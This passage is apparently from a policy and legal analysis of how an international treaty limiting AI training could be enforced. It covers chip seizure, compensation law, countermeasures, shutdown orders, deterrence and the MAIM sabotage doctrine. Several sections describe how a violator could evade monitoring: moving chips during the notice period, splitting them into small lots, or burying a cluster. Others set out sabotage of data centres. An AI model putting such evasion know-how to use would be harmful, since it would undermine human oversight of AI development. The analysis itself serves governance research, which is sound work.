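The treaty would also affect the market price of chips. A ban on large training runs would reduce demand, but the MIRI agreement would let its council limit annual production, which could make existing chips more valuable. In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the owner of pepper requisitioned during the Second World War was entitled only to the legal maximum price, even though the owner had hoped to sell it later for more. A court might similarly base the value of seized chips on the uses the treaty still permitted.

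If the government takes the chips only temporarily, courts usually measure compensation by rent. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the army had used a laundry for over three years, and the Supreme Court based compensation mainly on what it would have cost to rent. At $2 per chip per hour, a fairly typical 2025 price for H100s, a cluster of 10,000 chips would earn $480,000 a day before electricity and staff costs. After about 21 months, this rent would exceed the original price of the chips. Long custody of innocent owners' chips could therefore cost the government more than buying them, if a court treated the custody as a taking.

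These figures cover only the chips, so an order covering all the AI hardware would cost more. If the state broke the treaty, it would have to compensate innocent companies, so much of the financial penalty would fall on its own budget, which seems fair. If only the company broke the treaty, the compensation could be zero.

### Foreign investors and the Nexperia dispute

A foreign owner may also be able to use one of the more than 2,000 investment treaties that let companies from one country bring claims against the government of another, usually before an international tribunal. These treaties normally allow expropriation only for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process and with compensation. They cover direct expropriation, in which the state takes ownership, and indirect expropriation, in which the investor keeps its title but loses most of the value or control. The United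 States and China have no such treaty with each other, so an American investor in a Chinese cluster would have to invest through another country or rely on Chinese courts.

Governments can invoke the police-powers exception, under which a state owes no compensation for ordinary, non-discriminatory regulation made in good faith for the public good. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian company lost its claim over a Californian ban on a petrol additive that polluted groundwater. However, a good purpose does not always excuse a state from paying. In *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000), the tribunal held that the government had to pay in full for land it had expropriated for a nature reserve. The tribunal valued the land at $4.15 million as of 1978 but awarded $16 million, most of it 22 years of interest.

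A penalty imposed under a public treaty after a finding of breach would fit the police-powers exception fairly well if the investor's own company had broken the rules, but poorly if the government had committed the breach and took chips from a foreign investor who had done nothing wrong.

The Dutch intervention at Nexperia is a useful test because it resembles custody. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes basic chips, many of them for cars. In late September 2025, the Dutch economics minister invoked the 1952 Goods Availability Act because he feared that Nexperia's technology and production would move to China. Wingtech kept its shares, but Nexperia needed the minister's permission for major decisions.

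A separate court case had more lasting effects. Nexperia's non-Chinese executives asked the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to investigate the company, and in October the court imposed emergency measures on its management, as Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* describes. China responded to the Dutch intervention with export restrictions that disrupted car production. The minister suspended his order on 19 November, after about seven weeks, but Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) notes that he did not revoke it.

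On 11 February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, suspended, according to *Legal Analysis of the Nexperia Case in the Netherlands* (Chen and Wang, 2026). The paper connects the dispute to the old argument over when regulation becomes indirect expropriation.

Wingtech wants more than $8 billion from the Netherlands under the Dutch–Chinese investment treaty. Reports differ on whether it has formally started arbitration. Wolters Kluwer mentions a reported notice, while NL Times' *Chinese owner of Nexperia demands $8 billion from Netherlands over government takeover* (2026) says Wingtech announced that it will begin. A columnist quoted by Asia Times breaks the sum into the $3.6 billion purchase price, Nexperia's later growth in value and its future earnings. Adding all three would probably count some of the same money twice,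 since a company's value already reflects its expected earnings. Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reports that legal experts doubt Wingtech will get full compensation.

It helps the Dutch government that the minister's order lasted only seven weeks and that Wingtech never lost its title. Wingtech's stronger complaint is its continuing loss of control, but that results from a court case brought by Nexperia's own executives. A tribunal would have to decide how much of the damage the minister caused. A treaty body could face the same question if it froze a cluster for a week and a local court then kept it frozen for two years.

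Wingtech has also sued in a court in Guangdong, demanding 8 billion yuan ($1.17 billion) and full control of Nexperia, according to the South China Morning Post. The suit relies on China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out discriminatory foreign restrictions against them. A cloud company or chipmaker that disabled a Chinese owner's chips under an AI treaty could face a similar lawsuit, unless China exempted treaty penalties from this law when it joined the treaty.

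### Countermeasures between states

If a treaty gives its council the power to demand chips, the violator has already agreed to the penalty. Seizure is harder to justify when the council cannot act, for example because the accused state has vetoed the decision. Other parties might then turn to countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but that international law permits in response to a breach. The rules are usually taken from the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a guide to customary law.

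A countermeasure must aim to make the violator comply, not to punish it. The injured state must first call on the violator to comply, then announce its decision and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, cannot involve force, and must end when the violator complies. As far as possible, it should allow the injured state to resume its own obligations later.

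The last two rules strongly favour disabling and custody over destruction. If the United States refused to renew licences for Chinese chips after finding the hidden cluster, it could restore them once China opened the building to inspectors, whereas shredding Chinese chips stored in a third country would be permanent. An irreversible measure would also remove the violator's incentive to comply. The Articles require reversibility only "as far as possible", so a state might defend destruction if nothing else could stop dangerous training, but it would have to explain why it could not cut the power instead.

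A response to a treaty breach must be proportionate. In 1992 Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that this was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river. The same objection would apply to shutting down every chip in a country, including those in hospitals and banks, over one undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips. Cutting off about as much training capacity as the cluster provided would be easier to justify. The injured state might go further if it had good evidence of several hidden sites.

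Private owners may be able to claim compensation even for a lawful countermeasure. When Mexico taxed drinks made with corn syrup in 2002, it defended the tax as a response to American breaches of a trade agreement. Three groups of American investors sued and won. Two tribunals held that a countermeasure against the United States could not override the investors' own rights. The third accepted the defence in principle but found the tax disproportionate. A government that disabled foreign investors' chips to pressure their home state might therefore owe the investors compensation even if the measure was lawful towards that state.

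### Seizing chips by force abroad

Sending a team into another country to take chips without its government's permission would violate that country's sovereignty, and doing so with soldiers would normally be a use of force. The UN Charter bans the use of force against other states with two exceptions, Security Council authorisation and self-defence. The host government's consent is another lawful basis.

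A government should readily consent if a company has hidden the cluster from it. If the government owns the cluster, the Security Council could order it to surrender the chips, as it ordered Iraq to give up its weapons in 1991. But any permanent member can veto such an order, so this would work mainly against smaller states that no permanent member would protect.

The AI drafts therefore rely heavily on self-defence. Article XII of the MIRI agreement cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because of the scale and speed of the threat. Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state can strike first when an attack is imminent and no other response would work, but far fewer accept force against a danger that might develop later. The standard for imminent attacks is usually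 traced to the American response to a British raid on the steamer *Caroline* in 1837.

A forbidden training run would have difficulty meeting even the broader standard. Training a model is not an attack under the Charter, even if the drafts count unauthorised training beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a government could hardly claim that one more such model proved an attack was imminent.

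The drafters' best answer is that waiting might be fatal. If superintelligence could destroy humanity and nobody could stop it once it existed, the last chance to act would come before anything that looked like an attack. This argument would be stronger if better algorithms had made small training runs dangerous, or if inspectors had evidence of the violator's intentions. But it is open to abuse, because almost any government could describe a rival's secret technology in similar terms.

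The closest precedent, Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, is discouraging. Israel argued that it could not wait for Iraq to build a nuclear weapon, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack and said that Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress". Governments reacted less uniformly to later strikes on nuclear sites, but the law has not clearly changed in the attackers' favour.

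The parties might instead consent in advance. Under both drafts, parties agree not to treat measured Protective Actions as acts of aggression. An attacker could present this as permission. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey reserved the right to act to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in 1974, but the Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention. Advance consent would be more persuasive if it covered a specific act, such as removing chips from a named facility after a finding of breach, but the UN Charter still prevails over conflicting treaty duties.

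A temporary remote shutdown is easier to justify legally. It might not amount to a use of force, particularly if it damaged nothing and spared essential services, and it could then qualify as a countermeasure. A cyberattack that physically destroyed equipment, as Stuxnet did in Iran, would be much harder to justify.

Owners are unlikely to be compensated for property destroyed in military action. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court refused to compensate oil companies whose facilities in Manila the US Army had destroyed to keep them from Japanese forces. In 1998 the United States hit a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant with cruise missiles after linking it to chemical weapons. The owner denied the link and sought $50 million, but American courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the government had been wrong. An investor whose data centre was destroyed by mistake could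 also go uncompensated.

### Notice, appeal and return

The United States spent much of 2026 arguing about who could order an AI system to shut down and how its owner could object, a problem closely related to seizure. According to *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), it was still unclear by October who would give the order, what it would switch off and when it would be justified.

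On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its newest models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the government saw a serious cybersecurity risk in a method for bypassing one model's safeguards, while Anthropic thought the method had exposed only minor flaws. The government had not published the legal basis for the order. Rozenshtein considers the order legally plausible but thinks Congress should set clear standards and a process for such decisions.

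The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill from July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large AI company to restrict or shut down a system after certain serious incidents. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill requires the company to preserve the model and its operating records, which would help a court check the facts later, but does not provide for compensation after a mistaken order.

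Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told Reason that this government power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve such emergencies. Senator John Kennedy has proposed a different bill that would leave the switch mainly with developers. Világgazdaság, a Hungarian business newspaper, points out that this would entrust the final safeguard to companies competing to build more powerful models. War on the Rocks calls for a narrow emergency power with written reasons, strict time limits, proportionality and court review. It also treats assessing a risk and having the authority to act on it as separate problems.

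The House bill's basic rule would suit chips because it avoids the danger in the Euratom rule, which suspends a sanction during an appeal. If about 10,000 chips stay off throughout the seven-day internal appeal, an innocent owner loses about $3.4 million in rent at $2 per chip per hour. If they stay off during six months in court, the lost rent is about $88 million. A treaty could reasonably allow an immediate shutdown on limited evidence, as long as an independent panel had to confirm it within a week and somebody compensated the owner for a mistake.

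The panel should not consist of the governments that ordered the shutdown. The House bill's first stage has this weakness, because the secretary reviews their own order. The UN's terrorism sanctions had a similar problem. In 2001 the EU froze the assets of the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi because he was on a UN list, and he had no real chance to see or answer the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that this violated his rights. The Security Council appointed an ombudsperson to review such cases. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the sanctions end after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep them or a member refers the case to the full Council.

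Returning chips to their owner by default could work well in a treaty run by the United States and China. The chips would stay off during a quick review, and if the reviewers found no breach, the owner would get them back unless both powers objected. Neither power could then withhold a rival's chips on its own. The same rule would not help impose a penalty in the first place, since an accused power could still veto that decision.

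Returning the chips may not fully repair the damage, partly because the owner may fear that foreign inspectors have altered them. It would be useful to let the owner choose between the original chips and new ones with the same computing capacity, and to pay rent for the period of the shutdown. The owner's government could pay first and then recover the money from the treaty body, following the American law on chemical weapons. A private company would then not have to sue an international organisation.

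Seized chips should not be destroyed until all appeals are over. In 2018 the US government banned bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire much faster, and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. A federal appeals court refused to compensate owners in 2021. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had misread the law and had no authority to impose the ban. Owners who had handed in their bump stocks under protest could ask for them back, but many other owners had already destroyed theirs.

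## Who could carry out the penalty, and whether it would deter

Even when an order to surrender chips is lawful, someone must enter the building and carry it out. For the hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, that could be the local police, the treaty agency, the companies that supply chips and cloud services, a UN Security Council mission, or other countries' armed forces. They differ most in whether they can act without the host government's help.

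| Executor | Access | Skills | Authority | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Violator's own police, with foreign observers** | Full, if the government wants it | Can call on local engineers | Domestic law | Enough for any company |
| **Treaty agency's staff** | Only if the host admits them | Good at monitoring; would need a removal crew | The treaty and a council decision | None |
| **Suppliers and cloud operators** | Remote, through licences or accounts | Know the hardware best | Contracts and their home country's law | None |
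| **Security Council mission** | With the host's consent or under military pressure | Specialists lent by governments | Binding on all UN members | Whatever governments lend |
| **Other states' armed forces** | By force | Better at destroying than dismantling | Host consent, the Security Council or a disputed claim of self-defence | Large |

The local police are the best choice whenever their government wants the chips found. They can get a warrant quickly and make the building's engineers help. Foreign observers would still matter, because other governments may suspect that the chips have simply been moved to a state laboratory. The observers could check inventories, as they may when parties first gather their chips into declared facilities.

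A treaty agency would be better at watching chips than at removing them. Scher and colleagues point to the IAEA, which has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes AI inspectors who would work beside lab and data-centre employees, examine the hardware and question staff. Such inspectors would know how to shut down a declared facility, but they would be unfamiliar with a hidden one, and a few guards could keep them out.

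Suppliers can act from abroad, but only on chips that still depend on them for licences or accounts. They might be more useful if they lent technicians to the police or the agency. The Security Council has the strongest legal authority of the five but no army, so it depends on governments for troops and specialists.

### Timing

The estimate of three days for a forbidden run on the hidden cluster assumes 16-bit arithmetic and a training job that gets 40% of the chips' top speed. A violator could go faster by using FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits, because H100s calculate about twice as fast in it. Scher and colleagues consider 50% utilisation in FP8 realistic but optimistic. At that rate, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and 10,000 would need about 28 hours. The agreement counts FP8 operations in full, so using the lower precision would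 give no legal advantage.

The agreement also has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before it took effect. The hidden cluster would pass that limit in less than three hours.

| Period | Length | What the cluster could compute meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| **Time for the host to admit inspectors** | 24 hours | 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| **Time to acknowledge a complaint** | 36 hours | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
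| **Time to explain the suspected breach** | Five days | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| **A month of refusing entry** | 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

An accused government could let four forbidden runs finish before its explanation was due. The 24-hour rule is also too slow to stop any run that started more than about four hours before the council called for an inspection.

This is less alarming because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the amount of computation at which they expect models to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about three times the limit. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy the cluster for 12 days and one of 10²⁶ FLOP for almost four months, so a prompt inspection could interrupt either. But the safety margin would shrink if algorithms kept improving at their historical rate, which cuts the computation needed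 for a given ability by about two-thirds each year.

The easiest improvement would be to adopt a one-hour deadline, as in the INF Treaty. The host would have to cut the power within an hour of the council's call and could admit inspectors later. Observers outside the building could use thermal cameras to check that the chips were cooling.

### Removing the chips or cutting them off

Nvidia lists its DGX H100, a server that holds eight H100s, at about 130 kilograms, or 170 kilograms packaged. The hidden cluster would fill 1,250 of these servers and weigh about 213 tonnes packaged. With one server per pallet and no stacking, a large American trailer would hold 26 servers, so the crew would need 49 trucks. Each truck would carry less than five tonnes, because the trailers would run out of floor space long before they reached their weight limit.

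Removing and packing the servers would probably take longer than driving them away. If two technicians with a lift need an hour to disconnect a server, record its serial numbers and pack it, 25 pairs working ten-hour days would finish in five days. Shifts around the clock would cut this to a little over two days but require more than twice as many people. An order covering all the AI hardware would take longer, since the crew would also have to remove the switches, power supplies and cooling equipment.

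A crew that knows the building could cut its power in minutes. It is better to do this from inside, because backup generators may take over if the electricity company cuts the supply. Many data centres keep a day or two of fuel on site, which could be enough to finish a 28-hour run. But the owner can restore the power just as fast once the crew leaves.

Cutting the network links is slower but harder to reverse. A large training cluster typically has about one network cable per chip, so the crew would have to pull out around 10,000 cables. At ten seconds per cable, ten people would finish in just under three hours. Each server would then have to run alone, and a server with eight H100s would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The owner could reconnect everything, but would need the cables and probably several days.

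The crew should therefore cut the power first and take the cables away the same day, before it starts to pack the servers.

### A company hiding chips from a cooperative government

If a company has hidden the cluster from its own government, that government can carry out the penalty as ordinary law enforcement. It learns the cluster's location from the other party's complaint and can send the police that evening, instead of taking the five days it is allowed for a written explanation. Article IV of the drafts already requires it to stop the run. The foreign observers can arrive the next morning to check serial numbers and watch the chips being packed.

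The threat should deter most companies if domestic law already covers undeclared clusters. Managers might go to prison, the owners would probably lose the chips without compensation, and banks would be reluctant to lend against hardware that might be undeclared. A company has no good way to resist the police, but it could still bribe an official to warn it, or hope that the government values its AI industry too much to look closely.

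Breaches by companies that their own governments could police may be fairly common, even in the United States and China, where companies do much of the frontier development. If an American company broke the treaty, American police could still act against it, provided the US government wanted to enforce the treaty. Other governments would learn a lot from how the US government responded in the first day or two. If it sent lawyers to negotiate while the chips kept running, other governments would have to hold it partly responsible for the breach.

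### A smaller state that refuses to hand over the chips

The penalty can be carried out as law enforcement only while the host government is willing to open the building that houses the chips, because someone with lawful power over the site is then willing to use it. If the host refuses, other governments can only put pressure on it or enter without its permission, which could mean facing its soldiers.

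If the United States and China both wanted a smaller state's chips removed, they could put a great deal of pressure on it. Such a state normally imports its AI chips, so suppliers could stop replacements and repairs while the two powers imposed sanctions. Libya gave up its weapons equipment under similar pressure. But sanctions usually take months to hurt, and in one month the cluster could complete a run of 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 25 times the limit. The two powers would therefore need to decide early whether they were willing to use force.

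Soldiers could reach the site quickly but would have difficulty seizing the chips. They would have to occupy the building for two to five days while at least 50 technicians worked inside, then protect 49 trucks on the way to an airfield. A C-17, a large US Air Force transport aircraft, can carry about 77 tonnes, so the cargo would need at least three flights by weight and probably more because of its bulk.

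An attacker would more likely disable or destroy the cluster than seize it. Soldiers could pull out the cables and wreck the servers within hours. Bombing the transformers and cooling plant would probably stop the work for weeks, but many of the chips might survive, and the government could move them. Bombing the hall would destroy more chips, but it might kill the staff and would destroy evidence of what they had trained, which the attacker would need if it had to justify the strike.

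The United States or China could prevent much of this for a country it wanted to protect, since each has a veto in both the MIRI agreement's council and the Security Council. The penalty would then depend on a bargain between the two powers, and the 10,000 chips might be a minor part of it.

### The United States or China as the violator

No outside party could reliably take the chips from a cluster owned by the American or Chinese government. The police work for that government, the agency needs its consent, and it can veto Security Council action. Suppliers might slow the cluster down, but American suppliers have to obey American law, and China makes some AI chips itself. Sending soldiers to seize hardware from a nuclear-armed state would risk a war far more destructive than the breach seemed to justify.

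The MIRI agreement, drafted by Scher and colleagues, puts each power's inspectors inside the other's declared facilities. It requires American and Chinese inspectors to be present at any training run above 10²² FLOP and to approve it in writing before it starts. These inspectors could report a takeover immediately, but they could not impose a penalty that the host rejected, because the guards would work for the host.

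The other power would be left with steps it could take alone. It could resume its own frontier development or try to sabotage the cluster. If the parties had prepared for this, it could also refuse to renew chip licences or ask a third country to cut off the violator's hosted chips. These steps might hurt the violator, but they would be coercion by a rival acting in its own interests, and the rival could expect retaliation.

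Resuming development, the response that *Agreements Have a Clock* models, is the easiest threat to carry out because it needs no access to the violator's territory. The paper treats the threat as credible if catching up is worth the extra cost and danger to the country making it. But carrying it out would end the restraint that the treaty exists to protect. If both governments restarted their most dangerous projects over one hidden cluster, the penalty would probably do more damage than the breach.

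### When the loss of chips would deter

Strategists distinguish between deterrence by denial, which persuades an opponent that an attempt will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens to penalize the opponent afterwards. Taking chips during a model's training can do both. Once training is finished, taking them is mostly punishment, because the violator can keep the model.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let V be the value of the finished model to the violator and L the cost of the penalty. Inspectors catch the violator before the model is finished with probability p, and only afterwards with probability q. The violator's expected gain is (1 − p)V − (p + q)L, so the penalty deters a violator who cares only about this average if:

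L > (1 − p)V / (p + q)

Suppose there is a 10% chance of catching the violator before the model is finished and a 40% chance of catching it later. To deter the violation, the penalty must cost the violator at least 1.8 times what the model is worth. If the whole 50% chance comes before the model is finished, the penalty only has to match the model's value. The same seizure is therefore a stronger deterrent when detection comes early.

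If the 10,000 chips are valued at their price when new, $312.5 million, losing them would deter a violator in the first example who valued the model at less than about $174 million. If the council also took 100,000 declared chips of the same kind, that threshold would rise to about $1.9 billion. This might deter a company planning an ordinary commercial product, but it would not deter a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance, unless the government was almost certain that inspectors would catch it in time.

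A government that thought superintelligence would kill its own people would need no penalty to deter it. The threat of losing chips matters most to violators who want a better model but would not risk everything for it. The threat of prison could also deter individual officials and managers.

### The chance of detection

The hidden cluster is close to the size at which detection becomes difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 100,000 chips would be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably still fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

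Sales records help, but they leave many chips unaccounted for. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch had located facilities holding only 15% of the total, though it was looking just for large ones. The paper concludes that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A violator could assemble the hidden cluster of ten thousand chips, about 0.05% of the world's stock, from a small part of these.

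The people who work at a hidden cluster may be easier to find than its chips. A cluster of this size would need technicians, electricians and security guards, any of whom might talk. The MIRI agreement would protect workers who report a breach, cancel any confidentiality contract that forbids reporting, and have parties offer the workers and their families asylum. These protections could raise the chance of detection considerably in an open society, but less in a country that kept the workers and their families under close watch.

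### Dispersal and replacement

A warning also gives the owner time to move the chips. By the same removal estimate, 25 pairs of technicians working for the owner could empty the building during the five days allowed for an explanation. Searches of departing vehicles begin only after the council calls for an inspection, so the trucks could leave unsearched before then. A party that suspects a hidden cluster would do better to watch the building before complaining, or to request an inspection directly.

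An owner of 10,000 chips could divide them into 625 lots of 16, each just small enough to escape the rules on covered clusters. The agreement forbids dispersing chips for this purpose, and it counts chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, but inspectors would have to find hundreds of ordinary rooms to prove a violation. The owner would lose the use of the chips while they were scattered, which would be of some benefit to the other parties, but could gather them again once those parties were paying less attention.

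A state that makes its own chips could replace lost ones more easily. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. At that rate, replacing 10,000 chips would take less than three weeks, or a little longer if Huawei's chips were slower than H100s. Chinese capacity has probably grown since then. Losing the hidden cluster would barely reduce either power's total supply of chips.

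The MIRI agreement would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, which should stop a violator from replacing one hidden cluster with another. But it would also approve chip sales to any party by default. A government that surrendered 10,000 chips could apparently order 10,000 more the next day and run permitted work on them. To make the loss last, the council would also have to ban new purchases and, for a state with its own factories, lower the production limit.

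### The incentive to finish first

A violator that expects to lose its chips has a strong reason to finish the model first. It might skip safety tests, move every available chip to the forbidden training run, or release the model so that nobody could take it back. A penalty that is certain but slow could make the last few days of a secret project more dangerous than the months before.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, verification can calm the race while both are far from the goal, but near the end a rival that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system early to defend itself. The paper recommends combining verification with a way to share the benefits of AGI, so that coming second is less disastrous. For a chip treaty, this suggests offering all parties access to any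 advanced AI they eventually agree to build.

*Agreements Have a Clock* gives a much longer response time because it estimates how long a secret project would take to catch up with the leading country's frontier. In its main example, the country in second place starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. That would give other parties ample time to find and remove a cluster. But after two years of growth in computing capacity, the catch-up time falls to 5.7 months.

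The paper then calculates how much monitoring would deter a secret project, and whether both countries would still gain enough from the pause to pay for that monitoring. In the example, they would for 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not work even at the start. If the second country had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterrence would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

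These numbers depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they illustrate how a pause could weaken rather than predict when it would fail. They still give reason to worry about long agreements. In the paper's scenario, which comes from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. The model doesn't include chip seizure as a penalty. Seizure would presumably help by slowing the secret project, but only if somebody could carry it out.

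### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no council or removal crew. They argued that any major power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence before it succeeded, and that the expectation of sabotage would discourage everyone from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

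In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the sabotage would escalate from cyberattacks to the deliberate corruption of models and, in extreme cases, to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. The paper argues that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had enough ability to disrupt it, and governments could improve both.

MAIM differs from a treaty penalty because a state would act when it saw a threat, without waiting for anyone to find a breach. This avoids the veto and the five-day delay, and it is one of the few forms of pressure that could work between the United States and China. It also means the state making the accusation judges whether it is true. If the attack was secret, the target might not know which activity had provoked it, or might mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault and start again.

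Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) report and answer the main objections to the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues argue that a government might have nothing to lose by pursuing its project, because it would lose about as much by giving the project up voluntarily as by having a rival destroy it. David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI agreement, similarly doubts that a determined government would lose enough from an attack to deter it.

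Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would help even if it did not stop the project. The government would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would warn others of its intentions. This is plausible, but a threat that worked this way would slow the race rather than deter the project. A treaty answers Rehman's objection better because its members can keep using their chips to run existing models, so a violator risks losing something valuable that it would have kept by obeying.

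MAIM's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Abecassis argues that this could lead to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections estimate months to years. If Abecassis is right, neither sabotage nor a treaty penalty would come in time unless the red line was much earlier, which is an argument for the MIRI agreement's low limits on training.

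Rehman and his colleagues also worry that a government might attack too early because of poor intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold adds that sudden advances could catch states by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is a fair reply to people who prefer an unregulated race, but it is weaker as an argument against a treaty, since inspectors could check a suspicious building before anyone attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves favour verification as deterrence matures.

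Their case also depends on AI projects being exposed today. They say frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax. The hidden cluster is much smaller than a frontier data centre, and a commercial data centre already operates in a former mine at Lefdal in Norway. A government could therefore bury a cluster that broke the treaty's limits even if it could not bury a frontier project.

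*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could deter them only by threatening missile strikes, and the situation would be very unstable. MAIM's supporters want governments to avoid this kind of protection. But the same security measures keep criminals and terrorists from stealing models, so a government could strengthen its defences for good reasons and still alarm its rivals.

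### Sharing the power to shut chips down

Multi-sovereign deterrence, a 2026 proposal, would extend MAIM by giving many states the power to intervene. An international organisation would gather most frontier computing capacity into a few secure sites. The organisation could punish a member by restricting its access, first to the most advanced models and eventually to computing capacity in general. Harsher steps would need more votes.

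The members would also share an off-switch that did not depend on the organisation. About 30% of them, or 18 in a treaty with 60 parties, could shut down a dangerous cluster, although the proposal allows a higher threshold, perhaps even above half. The accused state could not veto the shutdown, and a group of allies could not block it by refusing to vote. As a last resort, a single state could attack the sites, which would be far from cities to limit casualties.

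This deals with the veto problem in the MIRI agreement, but a minority could then shut down chips for political or commercial reasons. A threshold above half would reduce that risk but make it easier for a powerful state to buy or threaten enough votes to protect itself. The two powers would also have to move much of their computing capacity to sites where other governments could switch it off, and neither has shown any sign of accepting that.

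If a major power kept chips without an off-switch on its own territory, the proposal would again rely on military strikes, with the same danger of escalation. According to the proposal, the alternative could be worse, because a nuclear power that expected a rival to gain permanent dominance through AI might attack the rival's data centres with conventional missiles and, if that failed, with nuclear ones.
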